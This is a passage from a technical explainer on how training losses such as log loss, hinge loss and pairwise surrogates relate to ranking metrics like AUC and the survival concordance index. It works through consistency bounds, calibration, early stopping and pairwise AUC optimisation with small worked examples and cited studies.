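The first step starts from an exact formula for regret in AUC, which Agarwal credits to Clémençon and colleagues. Each pair in the wrong order costs |η − η′|, and each tied pair costs half as much. If a model's estimated probabilities put two items in the wrong order, its errors on the two items must add up to at least |η − η′|. It follows that

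regret in AUC ≤ (average error in the probabilities) / (π(1 − π)).

The second step uses the fact that an average error is never larger than the square root of the average squared error.

The third step connects squared error to the loss. Agarwal calls a loss strongly proper, with constant λ, if reporting a probability q when the truth is η always raises the expected loss by at least (λ/2)(q − η)². The constant is 4 for log loss and exponential loss, and 8 for squared loss as defined above. For log loss, combining the steps gives

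regret in AUC ≤ √(excess log loss) / (√2 × π(1 − π)).

Logistic regression and boosting are therefore consistent for AUC, provided the model can represent any function and suitable regularisation controls overfitting. The theorem does not cover hinge loss because its minimiser does not determine the probabilities.

The table shows the furthest the formula allows AUC to fall below its best possible value. For scale, predicting 0.57 for items whose true probability is 0.5 gives an excess log loss of about 0.01.

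| Excess log loss | Base rate 50% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.283 | 0.786 | no guarantee |
| 0.001 | 0.089 | 0.248 | no guarantee |
| 0.0001 | 0.028 | 0.079 | 0.714 |

The square root makes the guarantee weak. When the two classes are equally common, guaranteeing an AUC within 0.01 of the best requires an excess log loss of about 0.0000125. In practice, nobody knows the exact excess, because calculating it requires knowing the lowest possible loss.

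An earlier bound from Kotłowski and colleagues is tighter when the classes are equally common. It limits regret in AUC to at most 2 × √(excess log loss), so an excess of 0.01 can lower AUC by at most 0.2, instead of 0.283. For unequal classes, the same formula applies to a balanced log loss, which gives each class half of the total weight. Agarwal objects that this weighting depends on the unknown base rate, so an algorithm cannot minimise the balanced loss directly. Kotłowski and colleagues had already argued that the base rate can be estimated from the data, and that the resulting error shrinks quickly as the sample grows.

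AUC can fall by much less than these limits. If a model gives the first two of the three groups the same probability, 0.75, its log loss is 0.042 above the minimum. Under Agarwal's formula, AUC could fall by as much as 0.59, but it falls by only 0.068. Agarwal also gives a tighter bound for data in which the values of η are well spread out, without many items near the same probability. As the spread improves, the exponent on the excess loss rises from one half towards two thirds. With an exponent near two thirds, cutting the excess loss to a hundredth cuts the bound to about a twentieth, compared with a tenth for the square root.

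These results limit how bad the ranking can be at a given loss. They do not imply that every reduction in log loss raises AUC.

### Why AdaBoost ranks well

AdaBoost's AUC came close to RankBoost's in Cortes and Mohri's experiments. Rudin and Schapire (2009) explained this without assuming an unrestricted model in *Margin-based Ranking and an Equivalence between AdaBoost and RankBoost*.

Let F₊ be the sum of e^(−s) over the positives and F₋ the sum of e^s over the negatives. AdaBoost minimises F₊ + F₋. RankBoost minimises the sum of e^(−(s₊ − s₋)) over all positive-negative pairs. Each term is e^(−s₊) × e^(s₋), so the sum factors into F₊ × F₋.

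Adding a constant b to every score multiplies F₊ by e^(−b) and F₋ by e^b. This leaves their product unchanged, but their sum varies with b and reaches its minimum, 2√(F₊F₋), when the two are equal. So if a model can add a constant to its scores, minimizing the sum also minimizes the product.

Of the four items from the first section, the positives have scores 2 and −0.5 and the negatives 0 and −2, which gives F₊ = 1.784 and F₋ = 1.135. Their sum is 2.919, and their product is 2.026. Raising every score by 0.226 makes both factors 1.423 and lowers the sum to 2.846, but does not change the product or the order of the items.

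AdaBoost can add such a constant if one of the simple rules it combines always predicts "positive". Rudin and Schapire prove that AdaBoost and RankBoost then reach the same AUC on the training data, as long as both run to convergence and no positive is tied with a negative. Conversely, adding ½ × ln(F₊/F₋) to all of RankBoost's scores gives it the same training error rate as AdaBoost. This would correct the kind of misplaced threshold that probably spoiled RankBoost's accuracy on the yeast proteins.

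The proof covers only training data, so it does not guarantee equal AUC on new items. AdaBoost and RankBoost can also differ if training stops early. Rudin and Schapire found that AdaBoost tends to converge faster for classification and RankBoost for ranking. They see no similar result for SVMs, because hinge loss is zero for items that are already far enough on the correct side, whereas exponential loss keeps falling as the distance grows.

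The equivalence means that AdaBoost ranks as well as RankBoost, but neither always gives the best possible ranking. Both minimise an exponential surrogate over the same family of scores, and the score that minimises the surrogate may not have the highest AUC in that family.

### When the model is too simple

A small example shows how far apart they can be. It has 20 items with one input, x: nine positives at x = 1, one positive at x = −20 and ten negatives at x = 0. Logistic regression gives each item the score a + bx, with intercept a and slope b, so only the sign of the slope affects the order. A positive slope ranks the nine positives above all ten negatives and the positive at x = −20 last, so 90 of the 100 positive-negative pairs are correct. A negative slope reverses the order, so only the ten pairs that include the positive at x = −20 are correct.

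| Model | Score | Mean log loss | AUC | Error rate at threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest log loss | −0.027 − 0.060x | 0.685 | 0.1 | 45% |
| Flat | 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Rising | −0.5 + x | 1.475 | 0.9 | 5% |

The line with the lowest log loss has nearly the worst ranking possible. It gives the outlier a score of 1.18, the negatives −0.03 and the other nine positives −0.09. The rising line has a better AUC and a much lower error rate, but it gives the outlier a score of −20.5, which adds 20.5 to the total log loss, more than twice as much as the other 19 items together.

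Every line with a positive slope has a higher mean loss than the flat line, which gives each item a probability of one half and has a mean loss of 0.693. As the slope rises from zero, each positive's log loss changes at a rate of −x/2. The nine positives at x = 1 therefore lower the total at a combined rate of 4.5, while the outlier raises it at a rate of 10. The slope does not affect items at x = 0, and changing the intercept does not help at this point. Because log loss is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards, the total keeps rising as the slope increases.

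By the same reasoning, the slope in any logistic regression with one input and an intercept has the same sign as the mean of the positives minus the mean of the negatives. Here the positives have a mean of −1.1 and the negatives a mean of 0, so the slope is negative. If the outlier moved from −20 to −8, the items would stay in the same order along x, but the mean of the positives would rise to 0.1. The slope would become positive, and the AUC would rise from 0.1 to 0.9. The log loss of a straight line depends on distances along x that have no effect on AUC.

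The pairwise versions of log loss and exponential loss have the same problem. They also give a negative slope here, because the outlier is 20 units from each negative and the other positives are only one unit away.

None of this contradicts the consistency theorems, which measure regret against the best function of any kind rather than the best straight line. In this data set, every item at x = 1 or x = −20 is positive and every item at x = 0 is negative, so an unrestricted model can bring the log loss as close to zero as we like. The best line has an excess loss of 0.685, which is far too large for Agarwal's bound to guarantee anything. Adding x² as a second input removes the conflict. The score 10x² − 5 ranks every positive above every negative and has a mean log loss of about 0.006.

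### How much the limits matter in practice

The outlier example is deliberately extreme. In a less contrived test, Kotłowski and colleagues compared linear models trained with pointwise log loss, pointwise exponential loss and pairwise hinge loss. They generated artificial data with 50 inputs and enough label noise to limit the best possible AUC to 0.9. Before they added noise, the labels followed a linear rule in some data sets and a combination of many threshold rules, which a linear model could not represent, in others. Each training set had 1,000 items.

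The choice of loss changed AUC by at most about 0.01. The model's limits mattered more. A perfect ranking by η would have reached an AUC of 0.9 whether or not the true rule was linear. The model reached roughly 0.87 to 0.9 when the rule was linear, but only about 0.76 to 0.84 when it was not. Changing from a pointwise to a pairwise loss recovered almost none of that shortfall.

Kotłowski and colleagues compared three methods on 11 public data sets, and pairwise hinge loss had the highest AUC on seven. Its lead over log loss was about 0.01 or less on six of those seven. On the seventh, a data set of surgery patients called Haberman, pairwise hinge loss scored 0.685 and log loss scored 0.618. They found no consistent advantage for any of the methods. They picked the regularisation strength that gave each method its best result, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

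*Directly and Efficiently Optimizing Prediction Error and AUC of Linear Classifiers* (Ghanbari and Scheinberg, 2018) gives more reason to think that the surrogate can matter for a limited model. If each class follows a bell-shaped distribution, the expected error rate and AUC of a linear classifier are smooth functions of its weights, so gradient descent can optimise them directly. The formulas need only the means and covariances of the inputs. Ghanbari and Scheinberg report that this often produced better predictors than logistic or hinge surrogates, even on data that were not bell-shaped. However, it would not fix the outlier example. With one input, their AUC formula is also higher for the direction in which the positives have the higher mean, so maximising it would again give a negative slope.

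Limits on the model can also hide a fault in the loss. Lyu and Ying (2018) point out in *A Univariate Bound of Area Under ROC* that SVMs often have a good AUC even though pointwise hinge loss is not consistent for AUC. This is probably because a linear SVM cannot give every item a score of exactly 1 or −1, as an unrestricted minimiser would. Its scores have to vary with the inputs, and they may follow η fairly well.

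Lyu and Ying connect hinge-type losses to AUC more directly. They take the sum of the k highest scores in the list, where k is the number of positives, and subtract the sum of the positives' scores. The difference is zero only when every positive outranks every negative. They show that it equals the total distance by which items lie on the wrong side of a threshold, when the threshold is chosen to minimize that total. This is close to a hinge loss without the required margin of 1.

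Divided by the number of positive-negative pairs, this quantity gives upper and lower limits on the share of misordered pairs, which depend on the gaps between neighbouring scores. In the four-item example, the two highest scores add up to 2 and the positives' scores to 1.5. Dividing the difference of 0.5 by the four pairs gives 0.125. Dividing 0.125 by the largest gap between neighbouring scores, 2, gives a lower limit of 0.0625, and dividing it by the smallest, 0.5, gives an upper limit of 0.25. The true share is 0.25. If two scores almost coincide, the upper limit becomes too high to be useful. The result helps explain why a hinge-type loss can produce a good order, but it does not make the hinge loss of an SVM consistent.

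### Large networks

A large neural network can represent the curved function that the outlier example requires, and far more complicated ones. This largely removes the conflict that arises when a straight line can fit one group of items better only by fitting another worse. The conflict remains if the network is small relative to the variety in its data, or if its training includes a strong penalty on large weights.

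Increasing a network's capacity does not add training data. Suppose no two training items have the same inputs and the network is flexible enough to fit every label. In the training set, each η then appears to be 0 or 1. In this noise-free case, an optimal classifier also ranks perfectly, so error rate, hinge loss and log loss can all lead to a training AUC of 1. But the true probabilities of new items may again be 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and a network that has fitted every training label may not have learned their order. Menon and Williamson warn that methods with the same ideal solution may perform differently on finite samples. The consistency of log loss is a reason to expect a good ranking from a large network only to the extent that the network's probabilities are accurate on items it has not seen.

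## How the loss can move without the ranking, and against it

Consistency describes where training ends up if the loss reaches its minimum. Most training stops well short of that, and people watch the loss along the way to judge whether the model is improving. Between two points in training, log loss can change while the order of the items stays the same, or improve while the order gets worse.

### Rescaling the scores

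Doubling every score in the four-item example raised the log loss slightly without changing the AUC or the error rate. The table shows the results for other multipliers.

| Scores multiplied by | Mean log loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.536 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.480 | 0.75 |
| 1.2 | 0.476 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.511 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1.425 | 0.75 |

Scaling up the scores lowers the loss on the positive at 2 and the negative at −2, which are on the correct side, and raises it on the misplaced positive at −0.5. The total loss falls until the scores are multiplied by about 1.2, then rises. Beyond that point, the losses on the two correct items can fall only a little further because they cannot go below zero, while the misplaced positive's loss keeps growing almost in proportion to its score. When the scores are tripled, the misplaced positive accounts for 1.70 of the total loss of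 2.40.

### When the loss improves and the ranking gets worse

Now suppose that training changes the four scores as follows.

| | Positives | Negatives | Mean log loss | AUC | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0 and 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0% |
| After | 3 and −0.1 | 0 and −3 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 25% |

Before the change, the ranking is perfect but every probability is close to one half, so the log loss is barely below the 0.69 that comes from giving every item a probability of exactly one half. Afterwards, the model makes confident, correct predictions for two items, which lowers the total loss by 1.24. The positive whose score drops from 0.1 to −0.1 adds back only 0.10, but it now ranks below a negative and is on the wrong side of the threshold.

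*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) separates the two effects using a standard split of a proper loss into calibration error and refinement error. Calibration error is the part of the loss that the best adjustment of the finished scores would remove, and refinement error is the part that would remain. With only four items, an unrestricted adjustment could memorise the labels, so we allow only adjustments that never reverse the order of two items, such as those fitted by isotonic regression.

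Before the change, such an adjustment could give both positives a probability of 1 and both negatives 0, so the refinement error is zero and the whole loss of 0.67 is calibration error. Afterwards, the best adjustment gives the top item 1, the bottom item 0 and the two misordered items in the middle one half each. The refinement error is then 0.35 and the calibration error 0.04. The scores in the rescaling table have the same order of positives and negatives, so their refinement error is also 0.35 in every row, and their loss changes only because the calibration error does.

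### Overconfidence late in training

A neural network often classifies nearly all of its training items correctly long before training ends. From then on, the easiest way to lower the training loss is to enlarge the scores. If the positives scored 2 and 0.5 and the negatives −0.5 and −2, tripling the scores would cut the mean log loss from 0.30 to 0.10, and enlarging them further would keep lowering it. But the model usually misclassifies some held-out items, which it does not train on, so the same enlargement eventually raises the held-out loss, as in the rescaling table.

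Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) documented this in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, using a 110-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. At epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to a tenth. The log loss and error rate on test images both immediately dropped. Over the rest of training, the test log loss rose while the test error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

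Their remedy was temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's scores by a single number fitted on held-out data. This shrinks scores that have grown too large overall, without changing which class the model picks. With two classes, it also leaves the AUC unchanged.

The problem has since become less widespread. Berta and colleagues note that models trained in a single pass over a very large data set are often well calibrated. They add that fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller data set, tends to worsen their calibration because it usually repeats the data for several epochs.

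They also work out a simple case exactly, using a linear model and two equally common classes whose inputs follow bell curves of the same shape. The error rate, the refinement error and the AUC depend only on the distance between the two classes' average scores, measured in standard deviations of the scores within a class. The probabilities are correct when the within-class standard deviation equals this distance, but training doesn't force the two to match. In the earlier bell-curve example the distance was 2.56, so a model whose scores had a standard deviation of 5 would have the same error rate and AUC but be badly overconfident.

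Recent experiments with language models show the same pattern, though not always for the same reason. *Switchcraft* (2026), a paper on routing requests to different AI models, reports 20 training runs of a small classifier from different random starts. The validation loss, measured on held-out items, was lowest at epochs 4 to 5 and then rose. Micro-F1, which combines the share of the model's positive labels that are right with the share of actual positives it finds, kept rising slowly to about 0.91. The paper attributes this to F1 rewarding ranking while the loss penalises poor calibration. But F1 at a fixed threshold of 0.5 depends only on which side of the threshold each item falls, so it is closer to the error rate than to AUC.

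Multiple-choice tests offer a better parallel to ranking. A language model's answer is the option it gives the highest likelihood, so its accuracy depends on the order of the options' losses, not their size. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes a conventional model with a billion parameters, trained 64 times over the same 1.5 billion tokens, or pieces of words. As the model overfitted, its loss rose on both right and wrong answers, but the average gap between them kept widening. A wider gap alone doesn't prove a better order, because doubling every score would also widen the gap without changing the order. The stronger evidence is that similar models continued to improve on the tests themselves after their validation loss started rising.

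Accuracy can also rise for reasons unrelated to the scale of the scores. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models on long worked solutions with a fixed number of updates, so more epochs meant fewer different examples. One model, Olmo3-7B, averaged 17.2% accuracy after one pass over 51,200 examples and 38.5% after 16 passes over 3,200, even though validation loss kept rising with repetition. However, models trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their answers within the length limit, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs, so much of the gain may come from learning to finish.

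Sometimes a model does get worse as its validation loss rises. In the same experiments, the smaller Qwen3-4B peaked at 29.1% after 8 epochs and fell to 12.4% after 128. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) reports a run of up to 180 epochs in which accuracy in mathematics declined as validation loss began to rise. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that after about two epochs, validation loss rose, the models' answers on the target task did not improve, and the models got worse at following general instructions.

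### The concordance index and survival models

The most direct test of whether a loss tracks a ranking metric during training comes from survival models in medicine, which predict how long patients will live or go without a relapse. Doctors often use the predictions to rank patients by risk, and researchers usually judge the models by the concordance index, AUC's counterpart for survival times.

Some patients' survival times are censored, meaning that the patients are still alive when the study ends or drop out earlier, so researchers know only that they survived at least that long. Suppose patient A dies after one year, B leaves the study alive after two, and C dies after three. A died first, so the pairs A–B and A–C are comparable. B and C are not, because B may have died before or after C. The concordance index is the share of comparable pairs in which the patient who died first has the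 higher risk score, with ties counting one half. If all the deaths happened at the same moment and everyone else were followed for longer, the comparable pairs would be the positive-negative pairs, and the index would equal the AUC.

Survival models usually train on a likelihood loss, the best known of which comes from the Cox model. For each death, the model's scores for the patients still under observation at that time are converted into probabilities of being the one who died. Each patient's probability is e raised to their score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over the whole group. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the patient who died. If two patients remain, with scores of 1 and 0, and the higher-scoring patient dies, the loss is 0.31. Tripling the scores lowers the loss to 0.05 without changing the ranking, which was already correct.

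Chen, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Value-Monotonicity Matters*, prove that rescaling almost any set of scores can lower the Cox loss without changing the ranking. If every score is multiplied by a positive number α, the second derivative of the loss with respect to α is the variance of the scores within each group at risk, weighted by the model's probabilities and averaged over the deaths. This is positive unless the scores within every group are all equal, so the loss curve bends upwards throughout and has at most one lowest point. Unless the model is already at that point, rescaling the scores in one direction, up or down, lowers the loss and leaves the concordance index unchanged. If every patient who died had the highest score in the group at risk, there is no lowest point and the loss keeps falling as the scores grow. On simulated data for 800 patients, rescaling alone moved the loss between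 about 5.7 and 14.2.

They extend the argument to other order-preserving changes and other likelihood losses. They conclude that once the order has settled, gradient descent mostly changes the size of the scores, so the loss carries little information about the index. They call the loss "uninformative" rather than "opposite" because when the index has stopped moving, its correlation with anything is mostly noise.

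Their alternative is a sigmoid loss. The loss for each comparable pair is 1 / (1 + e^(d/τ)), where d is the score of the patient who died earlier minus the score of the other, and the temperature τ is fixed at 0.1. The loss is close to 0 for a correctly ordered pair and close to 1 for a misordered one, so its average is close to one minus the concordance index. For the positive-negative pairs in the four-item example, the average loss is 0.248, and tripling the scores raises it to 0.250. The true share of misordered pairs is 0.25 in both cases.

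The approximation fails when many score differences are as small as τ. In the before-and-after example, the sigmoid loss, like log loss, moves the wrong way, falling from 0.27 to 0.18 while the AUC falls from 1 to 0.75. With τ at 0.01, it would correctly rise from almost 0 to 0.25. This is consistent with the theorem of Chen and colleagues, in which the error term grows with τ and with the number of pairs that have nearly equal scores.

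### What the survival experiments found

Chen and colleagues compared the losses on eighteen datasets of 197 to 9,105 patients each. Ten were tables of clinical and genetic data, four were medical scans and four were microscope slides of tumours. For each type of data, they used the same network and changed only the loss. The baselines were the Cox loss; MTLR, which divides time into intervals; and DeepHit and TripleSurv, which combine a likelihood with a ranking term. They used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the patients serves once as the test set, and repeated everything with three random seeds.

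They measured how well each loss tracked the index by taking the rank correlation between the two on validation data over the second half of training. They reversed the sign of the loss, so a correlation of 1 means the index always rose when the loss fell.

| Data | Index, sigmoid loss | Index, best baseline loss | Correlation, sigmoid loss | Correlation, baseline losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head and neck scans | 0.626 | 0.629 | 0.99 | 0.15 to 0.53 |
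| Liver scans | 0.607 | 0.586 | 0.97 | 0.23 to 0.52 |
| Brain scans, UCSF | 0.691 | 0.707 | 0.96 | 0.17 to 0.45 |
| Brain scans, UPENN | 0.634 | 0.631 | 0.98 | −0.11 to 0.29 |
| Slides (mean of 4) | 0.671 | 0.679 | 0.98 | 0.07 to 0.27 |
| Tables (mean of 10) | 0.785 | 0.781 | 0.96 | 0.13 to 0.50 |

The sigmoid loss therefore tracked the index far better than the other losses did, but it did not produce better rankings. It was ahead of the baselines on three rows and behind on three, and Chen and colleagues claim only that it matched them. Adding a likelihood term to it cut the correlation to 0.30 or less without raising the index, which fits their explanation.

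The correlation varied widely around these averages. On single datasets, it ran from −0.82 to 0.93 for MTLR, and it fell to 0.89 for the sigmoid loss on one set of brain tumour patients. The sigmoid loss correlates highly with the index partly because the two are nearly the same calculation on the same validation data, so they share even their random fluctuations. A high correlation between them therefore doesn't show that either one predicts performance on new patients.

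A more practical measure is how much lower the test index is when the checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) is chosen by lowest validation loss instead of best validation index. The difference never exceeded 0.011 on any dataset with the sigmoid loss, but it reached about 0.08 with DeepHit and 0.11 with TripleSurv.

These are worst cases, and the average drop in the test index was small for every loss. The largest drop came from a method that Chen and colleagues had to rebuild from its description because its code was not public. Choosing by the loss often worked better. For MTLR, it gave an equal or higher test index in all six groups of data, with gains of up to 0.035. For the Cox loss, the effect ranged from a gain of 0.014 to a drop of 0.013. The figures are also noisy. In one table, choosing by the loss raised MTLR's average index on the slides by 0.003, while in another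 it lowered the index by 0.014 to 0.045 on the same four datasets.

If you can compute the validation loss, you can usually compute the index too. Both need a score for every validation patient, and once those scores exist, counting the pairs among a few hundred patients takes almost no time. This weakens the argument for the sigmoid loss, which is that recomputing the index during training on large scans takes a lot of computation.

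### Choosing a checkpoint and deciding when to stop

When only the order matters, validation AUC is a natural target metric. The evidence supports using the target metric to choose a checkpoint once training is over, but not always to decide when to stop. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) examined the two decisions separately on 26 tabular and two image datasets. Its metrics included accuracy and macro-F1, which averages F1 over the classes, but not AUC.

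The table covers networks trained on the tabular data with log loss. Each figure is the shortfall that only 5% of runs exceeded, measured from the best test result at any point in the full run and given as a share of that result. Early stopping ended training after 20 epochs without a new best value.

| Target metric | Full run, choose by log loss | Full run, choose by metric | Early stopping on log loss | Early stopping on metric |
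|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 12.5% | 10.4% | 17.1% | 19.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 31.2% | 17.1% | 33.5% | 43.4% |

A likely reason for the reversal is that accuracy on a small validation set can stay the same for 20 epochs while the scores are still improving, so the stopping rule ends training too early. AUC moves in smaller steps because there are more pairs than items, but it can stall in the same way. A patience of 20 epochs was also very short for runs of up to 20,000. On the image data, choosing by accuracy was much better than choosing by log loss under both procedures, with shortfalls of 1.8% and 3.0%, compared with 18.3% for log loss.

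As a compromise, Berta and colleagues propose applying temperature scaling after every epoch and keeping the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss after scaling. This removes most of the effect of overconfidence but keeps a smooth measure that responds to small improvements. On tabular datasets with at least 10,000 items, it gave a lower final log loss than stopping on the ordinary loss in most cases, and often better accuracy and AUC. The results were less clear on small datasets.

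Comparing training runs by their loss is safer when the runs are alike. O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned two language models of about eight billion parameters with many combinations of learning rate and batch size, then had another model grade the answers on four business tasks. With the same model, data and fine-tuning method, lower loss went with higher quality, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88. This relationship did not hold across model families. Before fine-tuning, Llama models had a lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some tasks but got lower grades.

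Choosing a model by AUC alone is also risky, because AUC does not measure calibration. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a score of 2, or a probability of 88%, and 88 of them have the disease. Their mean log loss is 0.37. If every score in the model triples, the AUC stays the same, but the stated probability for these patients rises to 99.8% and their mean log loss rises to 0.72. A clinic that operates without further tests whenever the probability is above 95% would have retested all 100 patients under the original scores. Under the tripled scores, it would operate on all of them, including the 12 who are healthy.

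## Training directly on pairs

When a model is used for ranking, the obvious remedy for these mismatches is to train it directly on ranking. AUC is the fraction of positive-negative pairs that the model orders correctly, so the training loss can be computed over the same pairs, with a smooth function replacing the count.

### How hard each loss pushes on a pair

For a positive with score s₊ and a negative with score s₋, call m = s₊ − s₋ the margin. The pair is in the right order when m is above zero. Training on pairs minimises the pairwise surrogate risk, which is the average of some loss ℓ(m) over all positive-negative pairs. Its gradient with respect to the model's parameters is

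average over pairs of w(m) × (gradient of s₋ − gradient of s₊), where w(m) = −ℓ′(m).

Gradient descent steps in the opposite direction, so each pair pushes its positive's score up and its negative's score down in proportion to w(m). The table gives this weight for five common losses when the pair is badly misordered, slightly misordered, barely correct and safely correct.

| Loss | Formula | m = −5 | m = −0.5 | m = 0.5 | m = 4 |
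|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Squared hinge | max(0, 1 − m)² | 12 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−m)) | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | 148 | 1.65 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| Squared | (1 − m)² | 12 | 3 | 1 | −6 |

Hinge loss gives a badly misordered pair the same weight in the update as one that is barely in the right order. Logistic loss, which is also common in training language models on preferences, gives more weight to worse pairs, but the weight levels off at 1. Under exponential loss, a few very bad pairs can dominate the update. Squared hinge loss increases the weight steadily with the size of the error and ignores pairs with a margin of at least 1.

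Squared loss has the same weights for bad pairs, but its weight turns negative once the margin exceeds 1, which pulls the scores of a correctly ordered pair back together. In the four-item example, the margins are 2, 4, −0.5 and 1.5. Summing the weights for each item gives a downward push of 8 on the positive at 2 and an upward push of 7 on the negative at −2, although both were well placed. The misplaced positive at −0.5 gets a push of only 2 in the right direction.

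### Which pairwise losses lead to the best order

In *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* (2012, final version 2015), Gao and Zhou proved that when the model can represent any function, a pairwise loss is consistent for AUC if it is convex, differentiable, never increasing, and falling at m = 0. Logistic, exponential and squared hinge loss meet these conditions. Hinge loss fails the differentiability condition because it has a corner at m = 1, and they also proved that it is inconsistent.

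With a pointwise loss, an unrestricted model can choose the best score for each item separately. With pairwise hinge loss, the best margin between any two groups with different values of η is exactly 1. Three groups cannot all have this margin, because if the first scores 1 above the second and the second scores 1 above the third, the first scores 2 above the third, so the model has to compromise.

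Suppose three equally common groups have η of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 rank them correctly and give a total hinge loss of 1.06, up to a constant factor. Scores of 0, 0 and 1 tie the lower two groups and give the minimum loss, 1.04. Separating the lower two would reduce the loss by 0.10 on pairs between them, but it would also widen the gap between the top and bottom groups. That adds 0.12 on pairs in which the bottom group's item is positive and the top group's is negative. The tie lowers AUC by about 0.02.

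The failure depends on the data. For the earlier groups at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, pairwise hinge loss gives the right order, whereas pointwise hinge loss ties the top two. Gao and Zhou show that pairwise hinge loss is consistent when labels contain no noise, and that rounding its corner, however slightly, makes it consistent in general. A hinge with a barely rounded corner would behave almost the same as the original on real data, so consistency alone is a weak reason to prefer one loss to another.

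Their theorem does not cover squared loss, because squared loss rises again after m = 1. Yang and Ying still list it as consistent, and a direct calculation confirms this. The best score is a linear function of the probability that an item would be positive if the two classes were equally common, and this probability rises with η. The theorem's conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary, although Yang and Ying call them necessary in their survey.

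### Turning ranking into classification

Balcan and colleagues use a more general approach that leaves the choice of loss open. They take every training pair with one item from each class and train a classifier of any kind to predict which item should come first. To rank new items, they use the classifier to compare every pair, then sort the items by number of wins, breaking ties at random. Counting wins is necessary because the predictions may form a cycle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A.

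In a draft of the paper, they proved that the regret in AUC is at most four times the classifier's regret on pairs, whatever the data. They believed the true factor was two and gave an example that comes close to it. No such constant exists for classifying single items, since a classifier can have an error rate of 1% and an AUC of 0 when only one item in 100 is positive. A pair classifier that ranked that positive last would be wrong on all 99 pairs that include it.

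The guarantee requires comparing every pair of items at test time, which means about 50 million comparisons to rank 10,000 items. If the classifier just compares two scores, though, sorting by wins gives the same order as sorting by score, and the method reduces to the pairwise training above. The method still needs a surrogate loss, because the error rate on pairs is no easier to minimise by gradient descent than any other error rate.

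### Avoiding the pairs

Early methods for maximising AUC processed every pair at each step. Later methods for streaming data kept a random sample of past items in a buffer and compared each new item with the buffered items of the opposite class. Neural networks train on small batches, and the usual method forms pairs only within a batch. If 1% of items are positive, just over half of random batches of 64 contain no positives and therefore no pairs. Engineers can fix the share of positives in each batch, but if that share is one quarter, each positive appears about 33 times as often as each negative.

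Squared loss makes it possible to avoid pairs altogether. If a is the average score of the positives and b that of the negatives, then

average of (1 − m)² = variance of positives' scores + variance of negatives' scores + (1 − a + b)².

For the four items, this is 1.56 + 1 + 0.56 = 3.12. The last term is still awkward because it squares an average over the whole data set. Yang and Ying describe a solution from 2016, which uses the fact that u² is the largest value of 2αu − α² over all numbers α. With α as an extra variable, the averages are no longer squared and each item contributes separately. Training then becomes a min-max problem that minimizes the objective over a, b and the model's parameters while maximizing it over α.

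In 2021, Zhuoning Yuan and colleagues argued that squared loss is sensitive to noisy data and has a bad effect on easy pairs. They changed the last term to max(0, 1 − a + b)², which is zero once the class averages are far enough apart. This removes the 0.56 in the example, but the variance terms still pull the positive at 2 towards its class average of 0.75.

A system built around this loss won CheXpert, a Stanford competition in reading chest X-rays. The win doesn't show how much the loss itself helped, and such systems often begin training with log loss. Jia Chen and colleagues, who were not the group behind the survival study, made a smaller comparison on CheXpert images using the same network for every loss. Averaged over five conditions, AUC was 80.9% with log loss, 83.4% when training started with log loss and switched to hinge loss, and 83.1% when it switched to squared hinge loss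 instead. They used at most 12,000 training images, and log loss reached only 51.5% on another task with two conditions, so the baseline was weak.

### Why training on pairs can stall

Jia Chen and colleagues tried to explain why it helps to begin with log loss, even if the pairwise loss is closer to the aim. They call a pair severely misordered if the positive scores at least some amount M below the negative. Training stalls in what they call a bad region, where many such pairs remain but the updates hardly move the parameters in the direction that would reduce the loss on those pairs fastest.

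Both the average gradient and random variation between batches can change the model during training. The average gradient can be weak even when errors are common. A parameter change that would raise both scores in a misordered pair equally doesn't help correct their order. Gradients from different pairs can also cancel out, or the loss may put too little weight on the worst misordered pairs.

Progress then depends on the random variation. For a batch of B positives and B negatives, Chen and colleagues split the variance of the update in the chosen direction into two parts:

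variance = V₁/B + V₂/B².

V₁ measures how much the average push varies between items within each class. V₂ measures the variation that depends only on which positive is paired with which negative. Suppose positives come in two equally common kinds, as do negatives, and a pair pushes by +1 when the kinds match and by −1 when they do not. Every item's average push is then zero, so V₁ is 0 and V₂ is 1. With B = 32, the variance is about 0.001. If V₁ were also 1, the variance would be 0.032, or 33 times as large.

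The number of steps a randomly drifting model needs to cover a given distance is inversely proportional to this variance. Without V₁, the lower bound on the escape time therefore grows with B² instead of B. A loss on single items avoids this problem because the variance of its gradient falls only as 1/B, as long as the gradient varies between items in that direction. In a one-dimensional simulation with B = 8, 76% of runs with the larger noise crossed a barrier within 180 steps, compared with 3% of runs with the smaller noise.

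In real networks, the useful noise shrank faster than the usual 1/B but stayed well short of the full collapse in the theory. The researchers measured how fast the variance fell as B rose from 4 to 64, using saved checkpoints on three tasks. On logarithmic scales, a slope of −1 means the variance falls as 1/B, and −2 means it falls as 1/B². The slopes were between −1.03 and −1.10 where the average gradient was strong, and between −1.14 and −1.60 where it was weak.

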